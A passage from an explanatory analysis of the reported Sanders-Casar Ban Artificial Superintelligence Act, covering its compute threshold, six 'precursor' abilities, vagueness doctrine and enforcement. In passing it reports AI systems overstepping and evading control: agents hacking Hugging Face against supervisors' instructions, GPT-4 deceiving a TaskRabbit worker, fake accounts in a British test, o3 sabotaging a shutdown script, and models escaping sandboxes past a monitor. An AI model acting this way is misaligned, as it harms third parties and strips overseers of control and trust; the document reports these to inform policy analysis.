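The second test depends mainly on means, one of METR's three factors. An AI system that a single company can shut down cannot disempower humanity, so METR's conclusion implies that even the companies' unreleased models fell well short of the test in early 2026. METR did not consider how AI might indirectly undermine human control, so its report is not evidence about gradual disempowerment, which the second test doesn't cover either.

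The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries and international organizations, reached a similar conclusion in February. It found that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in a way that left people no clear means of regaining it, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously.

Both assessments predate the July incidents and the strongest current models, and more recent evidence suggests that the gap has narrowed. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported tests in which it told models to escape from deliberately weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. That skill could help a system avoid a shutdown, but real companies have stronger defenses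 than these sandboxes, and governments can cut off electricity or seize computers.

Current public models therefore almost certainly fail the second test if it requires the ability to disempower or destroy humanity as a whole. This conclusion is safer than any about the first test, because the models are much further from passing the second. A model might be able to keep running for a week against one company's wishes and still have no chance against the world's governments. The conclusion is less certain for models that companies have built since early 2026 and not released, because outsiders know little about them.

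The broad reading of "undermining the U.S. government" could bring current models under the definition. Agents that can break into Hugging Face can probably break into a poorly defended government office, and a prosecutor could argue that doing so would weaken the government. If a court accepted that argument, several current models would be artificial superintelligence under the September 3 summary, and much less capable hacking software might be too.

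## The wider class of advanced AI systems and the list of warning signs

A system that fails both tests for superintelligence can still fall under the bill in two ways. If its developer used a very large amount of computing power to train it, the bill would pause work on it and later require federal approval. If it shows any one of six listed abilities, which the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", the bill would forbid it. The second rule probably matters more for ChatGPT than the definition of superintelligence. This account relies on press reports of the September 23 text and on Reason's quotations from the bill as introduced.

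### The pause and the charter

An "advanced AI system" is one trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan, who took the figure from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The pause would start immediately and end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

No report mentions a deadline. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013, so a pause of two or three years is plausible. "Fully staffed" is an odd condition, because few agencies ever are. A president who distrusted AI companies could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

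After the pause, a company would have to go through several steps:

1. It would get a charter from the department, which Stan reports any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need.
2. It would submit a plan to the department before developing a system.
3. It would get final approval before releasing the system to the public.

Roll Call is the source for the last two steps. The "corporate death penalty" may also rely on the charter. OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, which federal officials don't normally dissolve, but a federal department could revoke a charter it had granted. The company would then lose its right to work on advanced AI, even if it still existed as a corporation.

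Some early reactions overstated the pause. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reproduced a post on X with 309,000 views saying that all AI development in the United States would stop. The September 3 summary refers only to "advanced AI development", though it doesn't define "advanced". A threshold of 10^25 would exclude a bank's fraud detector or a hospital's X-ray software by a wide margin. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, could see arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps even one lasting years, but he opposed the bill because its ban on superintelligence is permanent.

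### Products already on the market

The pause seems to apply only to new development. Cappelletti wrote that the bill would "temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI systems", and Roll Call and the September 3 summary also refer to development. Under that wording, OpenAI could keep selling the version of ChatGPT that existed when the bill became law, but it could not train a successor.

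A lot of what AI companies do falls between those two activities. Training an existing model further is presumably development, even when the purpose is to stop the model from helping people make weapons. Connecting the model to a new search tool may or may not count as development. A sensible law would allow safety fixes during the pause, but no report mentions an exception for them.

Existing products might also lose their protection when the pause ended. Sellers as well as builders would need a charter, so a company that only sold an old model would apparently need one too.

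### How to count to 10^25

Developers can estimate training compute with a short formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments it trains on. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

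A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 16.7 trillion tokens, therefore takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13 operations, or almost exactly 10^25. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 10,000 of them would finish the training in 29 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek assumed for its own training, the computing would cost about $14 million, which many companies could afford.

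For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should count only those parameters. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Counting all 671 billion would put the model at six times the threshold, when the correct figure is about a third of it.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | At least 10^25? |
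|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | No |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No |
| The example above | 100 billion | 16.7 trillion | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes, just |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models, from 12 developers, trained with over 10^25 FLOP, and the number has certainly grown since. The earliest was GPT-4, released in March 2023, at an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of the models behind ChatGPT, but GPT-6 Astra very probably took at least as much as GPT-4.

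Some of OpenAI's smaller models may fall below the threshold, but ChatGPT as a whole wouldn't be exempt if the bill counts the entire product as one system. It's harder to classify a product built from five models that each took 3 × 10^24 operations, because only their combined total passes the threshold. S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate, defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool", and a program could contain all five models.

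### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is a useful measure for a pause because a company knows it in advance, unlike a model's abilities. The company has to book the chips before training starts. Inspectors can also check the figure from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs a data center and a lot of electricity.

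Compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to a system's ability. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months as developers found better training methods. If that pace has continued, a developer could now match the original GPT-4 with about 4 × 10^23 operations, a twenty-fifth of the bill's threshold.

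Models below the threshold can already be very capable. OpenAI reported that training gpt-oss-120b, its downloadable model from 2025, took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the chips' full speed, which no developer achieves, that would be about 7.6 × 10^24 operations. At its highest setting, the model beat experts with doctorates on graduate-level science questions, partly by reasoning for longer before it answered. A limit on training compute doesn't cover that extra computing.

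Small models can also learn from the answers of large ones. The European Commission's guidelines deal with this by counting the compute a developer uses to produce artificial training data. It is unclear whether the Sanders-Casar bill does the same.

A fixed threshold also covers models that are no longer among the most capable. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP but is far behind the current leaders. As chips get cheaper, the pause and the charter would apply to more ordinary companies unless somebody has the power to raise the threshold, and no report mentions such a power.

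### Thresholds in other laws and proposals

The bill uses the same computing threshold as the European Union's AI Act but attaches much heavier consequences to it. Under the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", so its developer has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may keep selling the model and can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission can also change the threshold, or apply the same duties to a smaller model that it considers equally capable.

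| Law or proposal | Training operations | What happens above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 23 text, as reported | 10^25 or more | Pause, then charter and federal approval |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Testing, security and incident reporting |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Public safety documents and incident reporting |
| S. 2938 | More than 10^26 | Federal evaluation before deployment |
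| Draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute | More than 10^24 | Prohibition |

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, counts the computing used in later fine-tuning towards its threshold and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal evaluation program in S. 2938 would start at the same computing threshold, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarizes bills. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it. A model with 100 billion parameters would need to be trained on 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and probably only a few models had reached that level by mid-2025.

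The treaty draft, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, is the strictest. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. That rule would have barred DeepSeek from training V3, which the Sanders-Casar pause would have allowed. The researchers set the limit far below what frontier models use because they expect training methods to keep improving. For the same reason, lawmakers would have to lower a 10^25 threshold repeatedly to keep it effective for a decade, and each reduction would cover more harmless software.

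### The six warning signs

The list of precursor characteristics addresses this weakness, because it concerns what a system can do instead of how much computing went into it. According to Reason, the bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reporters have described five:

- the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
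- the capacity to get around restrictions and hack into computers
- the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- the capacity to deceive humans
- the capacity to modify its own functions

The sixth may be resistance to being switched off, though this is a guess. In the September 3 press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders gave "subverting shutdown commands" as its example of a dangerous ability, and none of the five covers that.

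AI research is on the list because it could lead to recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, calls AI research an especially consequential use of AI to watch. According to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, progress could be especially fast because automated researchers could improve training methods, data and the software around models without waiting for new chip factories.

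Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If doubling the total research effort more than doubles how efficiently software uses its chips, each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and progress gets faster. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows down again unless the company adds chips.

The other abilities are less obviously steps towards superintelligence. A system that can help design a nerve agent is dangerous, but that ability doesn't bring it closer to outperforming people at most things. Deception and hacking are more plausible steps, since a system would need both to escape human control.

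### Forbidden, or monitored and corrected?

Published descriptions of the bill conflict on what happens to a system with one of these abilities. According to Sanders and Casar's September 3 summary, the new agency would monitor frontier systems and "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities". Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. But Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with precursor characteristics.

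The introduced bill forbids systems that display any of the six warning signs. Reason, which links to the official text, reports that no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, and that deployment includes use inside a company. Reason's article is an opinion piece against the bill, but its account matches what Casar told reporters. Stan's description is also consistent with it, because Congress can call an ability a warning sign and also prohibit systems that have it.

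Removing a forbidden ability could still be part of enforcement. If the department supervised the removal and it worked, the system would presumably become legal again. Until then, the company would be breaking the law by keeping the system.

The words "possess" and "fund" also go further than the September 3 wording on superintelligence, which covers only developing and deploying. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic. If a Claude model displayed one of the six abilities, new investment from either company could be illegal, even if neither helped build the model.

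Other lawmakers have proposed milder rules. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the Office of Rep. George Whitesides announced a House bill that would monitor how capable frontier systems are becoming at AI research. Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it with Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican. In Britain, a private member's bill would monitor and curtail precursors to superintelligence, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but the firm notes that such bills very rarely become law.

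### Current models and the six abilities

Sanders and Casar have described current models as having two of the abilities. In their September press release, quoted in Reason, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI".

There is strong evidence that leading AI models can hack into computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Sanders's office reports that Anthropic and Meta have also acknowledged that their AI hacked into other companies' systems. A defendant could dispute which model did what, but could hardly deny that leading models have this ability.

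Reason concedes that people could debate whether the doubled pace that METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating AI research, but argues that "automate" needs no such adverb. The argument about automation is the weaker one, because the bill refers to automating "the process" of research and development, and no current model can run that whole process well. When Epoch had models try to invent a training technique, they fell far short. A prosecutor would do better to argue acceleration, since most people would consider a doubling great.

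"Uplift" means giving someone more help than they could get elsewhere, such as from a search engine or a textbook. In May 2025, Anthropic added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent two months later, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice make them. Models have improved a great deal since then. The best ones could probably provide some uplift with their safeguards off, though the companies have good reasons not to publish the details.

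A company could argue that a model doesn't "display" an ability it refuses to use, and it might make a similar argument about "exhibit" in the first test. But if testers switched off the refusals and the model then gave useful instructions for making a nerve agent, a prosecutor could say that this one result was enough.

Deception is the easiest ability to show. During tests before its release in 2023, GPT-4 told a worker on the website TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. Claude Mythos 5's fake accounts in the British test were more elaborate. But if only capacity matters, no such incident is needed, because any chatbot that can write a convincing false excuse for missing work has the capacity to deceive.

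Whether a system counts as self-modifying depends on what "functions" means. In 2025, researchers at Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia built an agent that rewrote its own software, which raised its score on a set of programming problems from 20% to 50%. The underlying model's parameters didn't change. If the surrounding software counts, most current coding agents qualify, since an agent that can edit files can edit its own instructions. If only parameters count, an agent would need access to its own parameters and enough chips to retrain them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers' agents that access, but anyone with the hardware could give it to a downloadable model.

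Resistance to shutdown, if it is on the list, would also cover some existing models. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even after being instructed to allow the shutdown.

Any one ability on the list is enough, so ChatGPT and its main competitors almost certainly fall under the ban as Reason describes it, whichever humans a court compares them with in the first test. This also leaves little for the charter system to approve, because a company would need a system trained with at least 10^25 operations that could not deceive anyone, break into computers or greatly speed up AI research. Removing those abilities from a general-purpose model would probably ruin it for ordinary work, because a model that can find security holes to fix them can also exploit them. Unless the department read the list narrowly, the pause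 would effectively be permanent for the most capable models.

The list could also cover systems far too small for the pause. Researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used an AI model called Evo to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of them worked. These viruses are harmless to people, but the ability to design a genome is relevant to biological weapons. The largest Evo model took only about 2 × 10^24 operations to train. Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players in 2019, took about $150 worth of computing to train. It wins partly by bluffing, so on a literal reading of the list it has the capacity to deceive humans.

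## Whether the definition is precise enough for a criminal law, and who would apply it

US courts demand more precision from a law that can send people to prison than from one that only requires paperwork. The second test would probably be precise enough, apart from the September 3 phrase about undermining the US government. The first test is more likely to be found too vague, because neither the September 3 summary nor any report of the September 23 text specifies which humans a system has to match or exceed. A court probably wouldn't strike down the whole definition, but it might well throw out a prosecution over a system like ChatGPT. Everything here about the later text, including the version introduced in the Senate, comes from press reports.

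### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

The Constitution's guarantee of due process makes a criminal law void if it is too vague. In the 1970s, California police stopped or arrested Edward Lawson about 15 times in under two years. State law required people who wandered the streets to give officers "credible and reliable" identification on request. The Supreme Court struck that law down in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983). It held that ordinary people must be able to understand what a criminal law forbids, and that the law must give police and prosecutors enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. The Court considered the second requirement more important. California's law gave no such guidance, so each officer could decide what counted as credible.

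*Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a federal law that set a 15-year minimum sentence for people caught with a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug crimes. One clause defined violent felonies to include any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine the ordinary way of committing a crime such as burglary, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide whether that was dangerous enough. The Court held that the clause was void because it left unclear both how to estimate the risk and how much risk was required. It also held that a vague law can be void even if some conduct clearly falls under it. But the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to what a defendant actually did.

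In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the prosecutor has to prove, not merely when that fact is hard to prove. The bill's two tests differ sharply in how clearly they identify that fact.

### The first test: easy to measure, hard to interpret

A company could test its system on a thousand tasks and still not know whether the system was legal. Suppose everyone agrees that it beats typical adults in 70 of 100 equal domains and typical professionals in 20. Under the September 23 wording, as Stan reported it, the system is artificial superintelligence if "human" means a typical adult, but not if it means a typical professional. The September 3 wording adds a similar uncertainty about how many domains make "a broad range".

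The government's best reply is that a jury would judge a real system, which under Johnson is much less of a problem than judging an imaginary burglary. Criminal laws often use words like "reasonable" and "substantial", and juries apply them. But to apply those words, a jury usually has to place something on one scale, whereas under the first test it would also have to choose the scale.

A judge could save the test by reading it narrowly. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court saved a vague fraud law about "honest services" by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks. Under the long-standing rule of lenity, courts also resolve serious doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. A judge following *Skilling* and lenity might read "human" to mean the best human experts, which would exempt current models. But the Court in *Skilling* relied on decades of earlier decisions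 showing that bribes and kickbacks were the core of the offense, and a judge reading a new law about superintelligence would have no such decisions to rely on.

The risk of arbitrary enforcement is at least as serious. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell products that arguably meet the first test, so the Justice Department could charge only the company that had angered the president. Prosecutors would have much the same discretion as the officers who repeatedly stopped Lawson.

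These arguments would help a company with a borderline system much more than one whose system outperformed every human at nearly everything. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court held that people whose conduct a law clearly forbids can't complain that the law is vague as applied to other people's conduct.

### The second test: easier to interpret, hard to prove

Cappelletti reported that the September 23 text uses the phrase "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", and its core meaning is fairly clear. Most people would recognize that the law forbids a system that could kill or subjugate everyone. The main uncertainty is how likely the system must be to succeed, which resembles applying the ordinary "substantial risk" standard to a real system.

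The second test would probably survive a challenge for vagueness. Proving a violation would be far harder, because a jury would have to find beyond a reasonable doubt that a system could do something no system had ever done, so the test is unlikely to produce many convictions.

During the Civil War, Congress made it a crime to conspire to overthrow the government by force, and federal criminal law has used the word "overthrow" ever since. The word "undermining" in the September 3 summary has no such history to limit its meaning. If the word is still in the bill, a court could strike it and keep the rest of the definition.

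### Vague words in the list of warning signs

Most of the precursor characteristics the bill lists are clear but broad. "The capacity to deceive humans", for example, is easy to understand but covers nearly every chatbot. Some of the other wording is less clear. A court would have to decide how much a system must speed up AI research to "greatly accelerate" it, and how much help with a weapon counts as "uplift".

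Reason objects that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the introduced bill and is not defined. That probably matters little in a prosecution, because the item on AI research has its own wording. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence could be a bigger problem. If the six characteristics are only examples, a prosecutor could add others, such as skill at mathematics or a good long-term memory, and the rule would become about as vague as the clause in *Johnson*. Reason's description suggests that the ban covers only the six.

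### Nuclear materials and imitation drugs

Sanders and Casar compare their prison term with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Nuclear law is far more precise than their definition, at least about materials. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a company needs a license to possess "special nuclear material", which means plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and anything else the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adds. A laboratory can tell isotopes apart, since they are forms of an element whose atoms differ in mass.

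The commission also uses a formula to decide which sites need the strictest security:

formula grams = grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium)

Uranium-235 counts only if it makes up at least 20% of the uranium. The strictest rules start at 5,000 formula grams. A site with 1,000 grams of qualifying uranium-235 and 1,600 grams of plutonium has exactly 5,000 formula grams. With one gram less plutonium, it would have 4,997.5 and fall below the threshold.

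Congress defined an atomic weapon as a device that uses atomic energy and whose principal purpose is to be a weapon or to help develop one. This is looser than a definition by weight, but it causes little trouble because nobody builds a nuclear bomb by accident and anyone who tries needs the controlled materials first.

Drug law has a much vaguer rule. In the early 1980s, underground chemists evaded the list of banned drugs by slightly altering the molecules. Congress responded in 1986 with a law against analogues, meaning substances with a chemical structure "substantially similar" to that of a drug on either of the two most restricted lists. The law applies only if the substance is meant for human consumption and either it has a similar effect or the seller intends or claims that it does. It includes no measure of similarity, so chemists often testify for both sides. Appeals courts have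 repeatedly upheld the law, but in *United States v. Forbes* (1992) a federal judge in Colorado found it too vague as applied to one drug, after chemists disagreed about whether the drug resembled a banned one.

The Sanders-Casar bill resembles nuclear law in its overall design. It would license systems above a measured amount of training compute, much as nuclear law licenses materials, and ban an end product defined by what it can do. But a company can build superintelligence by accident, so the wording of the ban matters more than the definition of an atomic weapon does. The ban's first test resembles the drug analogue law but is less precise, because it compares a system with an unspecified human, while a chemist knows which molecule to compare with the suspect one.

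### What a defendant would have to know

The Supreme Court interpreted the analogue law in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Stephen McFadden had sold stimulants known as bath salts to a store in Virginia, and argued that he didn't know they were illegal analogues. The Court held that prosecutors must prove either that the seller knew the substance was illegal under the drug laws, even if he didn't know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he didn't know it was illegal. The Court added that requiring knowledge makes a law less vague and limits prosecutors' discretion.

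Recklessness is enough for a conviction under the bill, according to Reason. An executive who started a training run after reading an internal estimate that it had a 30% chance of producing a banned system could be guilty. If the executive had commissioned a careful estimate that put the chance as tiny, they would have a good defense even if the run did produce a banned system. By contrast, the federal ban on developing atomic weapons applies only to people who participate "knowingly", although its minimum sentence of 25 years is longer than the bill's maximum of 20.

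Evidence that a company knew of a risk is already accumulating. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported that OpenAI's agents had acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. OpenAI could hardly claim in a later case that it had never considered that its agents might hack into computers. This evidence would matter mainly for the list of warning signs, because the attack is weak evidence of whether a system exceeds humans in most domains.

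A state-of-mind requirement protects people who are mistaken about facts better than it protects people who are unsure what a law means. If a laboratory error leads a chemist to think a powder is harmless, the chemist lacks the knowledge that *McFadden* requires. But an AI company may know its system's exact scores and be unsure only whether they exceed "human" performance. Ignorance of the law is rarely a defense, so a memo from the company's lawyers arguing that "human" means the best expert might not protect it. The federal offense of possessing nuclear material without a license gives defendants more protection because it requires a "willful" violation, which in criminal law usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful.

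There is a good argument for the bill's recklessness standard, which Reason counts among the bill's faults. If the law required knowledge, a company might protect itself by testing as little as possible. Courts do treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but prosecutors would have to prove that the avoidance was deliberate. Under a recklessness standard, a company that sees a serious risk and doesn't check is already at fault. The standard would be much fairer with a clear definition, because people can't sensibly weigh the risk of building a superintelligence if they can't tell what counts as one.

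The September 3 summary also sets penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. An attempt ordinarily requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. The company Safe Superintelligence announced in 2024 that a safe superintelligence was its only goal and product. If it started a large training run after the bill became law, that announcement would help prosecutors prove intent, even if the run failed. A company trying to make a better office assistant would not be guilty of an attempt, but it could be guilty of recklessness if it produced a superintelligence.

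### Learning what a model can do after training it

The ban covers development, but a developer may not learn what a model can do until after developing it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, but that some specific abilities remained hard to forecast. A company can therefore estimate how good its next model will be in general without knowing whether it could run a business or hack into a bank.

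Testing copies of the model during training would help, because the company could stop if scores were climbing towards the threshold. But an unfinished model can look weaker than it is, because developers usually wait until the end of training to add much of its skill at following instructions and using tools.

If the final tests show that a finished model is artificial superintelligence, the company has already developed it. Whether that was a crime depends on whether the company was reckless beforehand, but any later deployment, even inside the company, would be intentional. Merely keeping the model could be a separate crime if it shows one of the six warning signs, because the introduced bill also forbids possessing such systems. The company would need some time to secure the model and call the authorities, but no report mentions a grace period.

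No report mentions a safe harbor (a rule that protects developers who take specified precautions) or a duty to test before or during training. The closest thing is Roll Call's report that the new department would review plans before development, but nothing suggests that an approved plan would protect a company whose model turned out to be superintelligent.

Case law might give such a company some protection. In *United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp.* (1973), the government prosecuted a company for discharging waste into a river without a permit. The Supreme Court held that the company could defend itself by showing that the government's regulations had misled it into thinking it needed no permit. A developer could make a similar argument if officials had approved its training run. The argument would be weaker if the model proved far more capable than the plan predicted,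 because officials would have approved only the plan.

A duty to report would raise a problem of self-incrimination. In *Haynes v. United States* (1968), the Court held that the government couldn't convict a man for failing to register an illegal gun, because registering it would have amounted to a confession. Executives have this privilege against self-incrimination, though corporations don't. Congress could solve the problem by barring prosecutors from using a prompt report as evidence against the person who made it. The EU's AI Act treats late discovery as an administrative matter, giving a developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the criteria for systemic risk, or after the developer learns that it will.

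The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which punish conduct that was legal when it happened. Prosecutors therefore couldn't charge OpenAI for having developed today's ChatGPT before a ban passed, but they could charge it for continuing to run a banned system afterwards.

### Who decides that a system is covered

According to the September 3 summary, a new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban, and an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board of experts would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice. Roll Call describes the same advisory role in the later text, so the board apparently couldn't declare a system illegal by itself.

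The Justice Department would ordinarily bring a criminal case, the judge would decide what the definition means, and the jury would decide whether the AI system meets it. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Gaudin* (1995) that a jury must decide every element of a crime, including those that combine law and fact. Twelve people with no background in AI might therefore have to decide, after hearing experts disagree, whether a model exceeds human performance in most domains. To convict, all twelve would have to be convinced beyond a reasonable doubt that it does. A finding by the Department of Artificial Intelligence could be evidence, but it wouldn't bind the jury.

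The department would have more freedom outside criminal court. It could refuse to approve a system or revoke a company's charter, and perhaps order a system's destruction. A company could ask a judge to review such a decision, but judges usually accept an agency's factual findings if there is reasonable evidence for them. The department could therefore treat a system as artificial superintelligence even if a jury would not. A company would need a hearing before it deleted every copy of a model, because it couldn't recover the model afterward, but no report describes such a hearing.

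### What rules could fix

The department could remove much of the vagueness by regulation. It could define "human" as the median professional in each of 40 listed occupations, and "exceeds" as leading by more than the margin of error. It could also specify which tools and how much computing time testers must give a system, and publish a procedure for developers to get an official answer before a training run.

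When courts decide whether a law is too vague, they consider whether regulations could clarify it. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a town ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed" for use with illegal drugs. The Court noted that the town could adopt regulations to narrow the wording, and that businesses can often ask what a law means before they act. But the penalties in that case were fines, and a court would be less tolerant of a vague law that could send people to prison.

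The department's rules might also come after the ban takes effect. If the permanent ban started immediately, as Stan reported the pause would, companies would have only the statute to guide them until the department wrote the rules.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) limits how much authority those rules would have. It ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had for forty years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges now have to find the best reading themselves, though an agency's expertise may persuade them. If the department decided that "human" meant a typical adult, a judge who thought it meant a professional would have to reject the department's reading.

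Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term. A court would then check only that the agency had stayed within that power and reasoned sensibly. A sentence authorizing the department to define "human cognitive performance" would therefore make its rules much more secure, but no report mentions one.

Even with that power, the department couldn't change clear words in the statute. In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Court rejected a regulation that classed bump stocks, devices that help a rifle fire rapidly, as machine guns. The government had treated most of them as legal for years before it issued the regulation. If the final bill reads "exceeds", the department couldn't ban systems that only match people.

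The law could instead let the department name particular systems. The Attorney General can temporarily add a new drug to the banned list, which makes selling it a crime. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991) because Congress had set conditions for using it. A public list of banned models would give everyone fair notice. But officials can't list a model that nobody has built, so this approach would work for deployment but not development.

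### Objections to the definition and objections to any ban

Many published reactions are about whether to ban superintelligence at all. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, issued its statement on the day of the announcement, before the text was public. Its president, Daniel Castro, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Better drafting wouldn't answer that objection, though a narrower definition would reduce the losses Castro fears. Marcus opposes the ban because it is permanent, and also objects that the United States would be adopting it alone. He does support creating an AI agency, as he told the Senate in 2023.

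The Alliance for Secure AI is closer to the sponsors. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, asked for a more measured approach, but in the statement Roll Call quoted, he did not object to any particular phrase in the bill. In an op-ed on September 2, he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping. Such a deal would probably need a different definition from the bill's, because inspectors could verify a limit on computing power much more easily than a comparison with human performance.

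Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar also rejected voluntary commitments based on each company's tolerance for risk, which he said "is not how this works in any other industry".

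The AI company employees who endorsed the bill also focused on the danger. In a statement that Cappelletti quoted, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, argued against gambling on a technology that could turn out very well or very badly. Swante Scholz, the Google DeepMind engineer, said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees know the technology well and could become subject to the law, so their support is some evidence that the risk is serious, but it doesn't show that the definition is clear.

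One defense of loose wording follows from their fears. If a mistake could kill everyone, it may be good for companies to stay well away from an uncertain line, even if they give up some useful products. That is a reasonable argument for a low threshold, but Congress could set one in clear words. The argument is also weak in court, because in *Kolender* the Supreme Court accepted that fighting crime was a weighty concern but held that it couldn't justify a vague law.

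Reason makes both kinds of objection. It complains that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, a complaint that would apply to almost any preventive law, including plutonium licensing. Its points about recklessness and the undefined term concern the drafting, which Congress could fix without giving up the ban.

The "skinny bill" Casar has suggested against recursive self-improvement would avoid comparing AI with humans across many domains. But when an interviewer asked how it would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose item on AI research covers systems that can "automate or greatly accelerate" that research. If the narrower bill kept those words, a jury would still have to decide how much a system must speed up research to "greatly accelerate" it.
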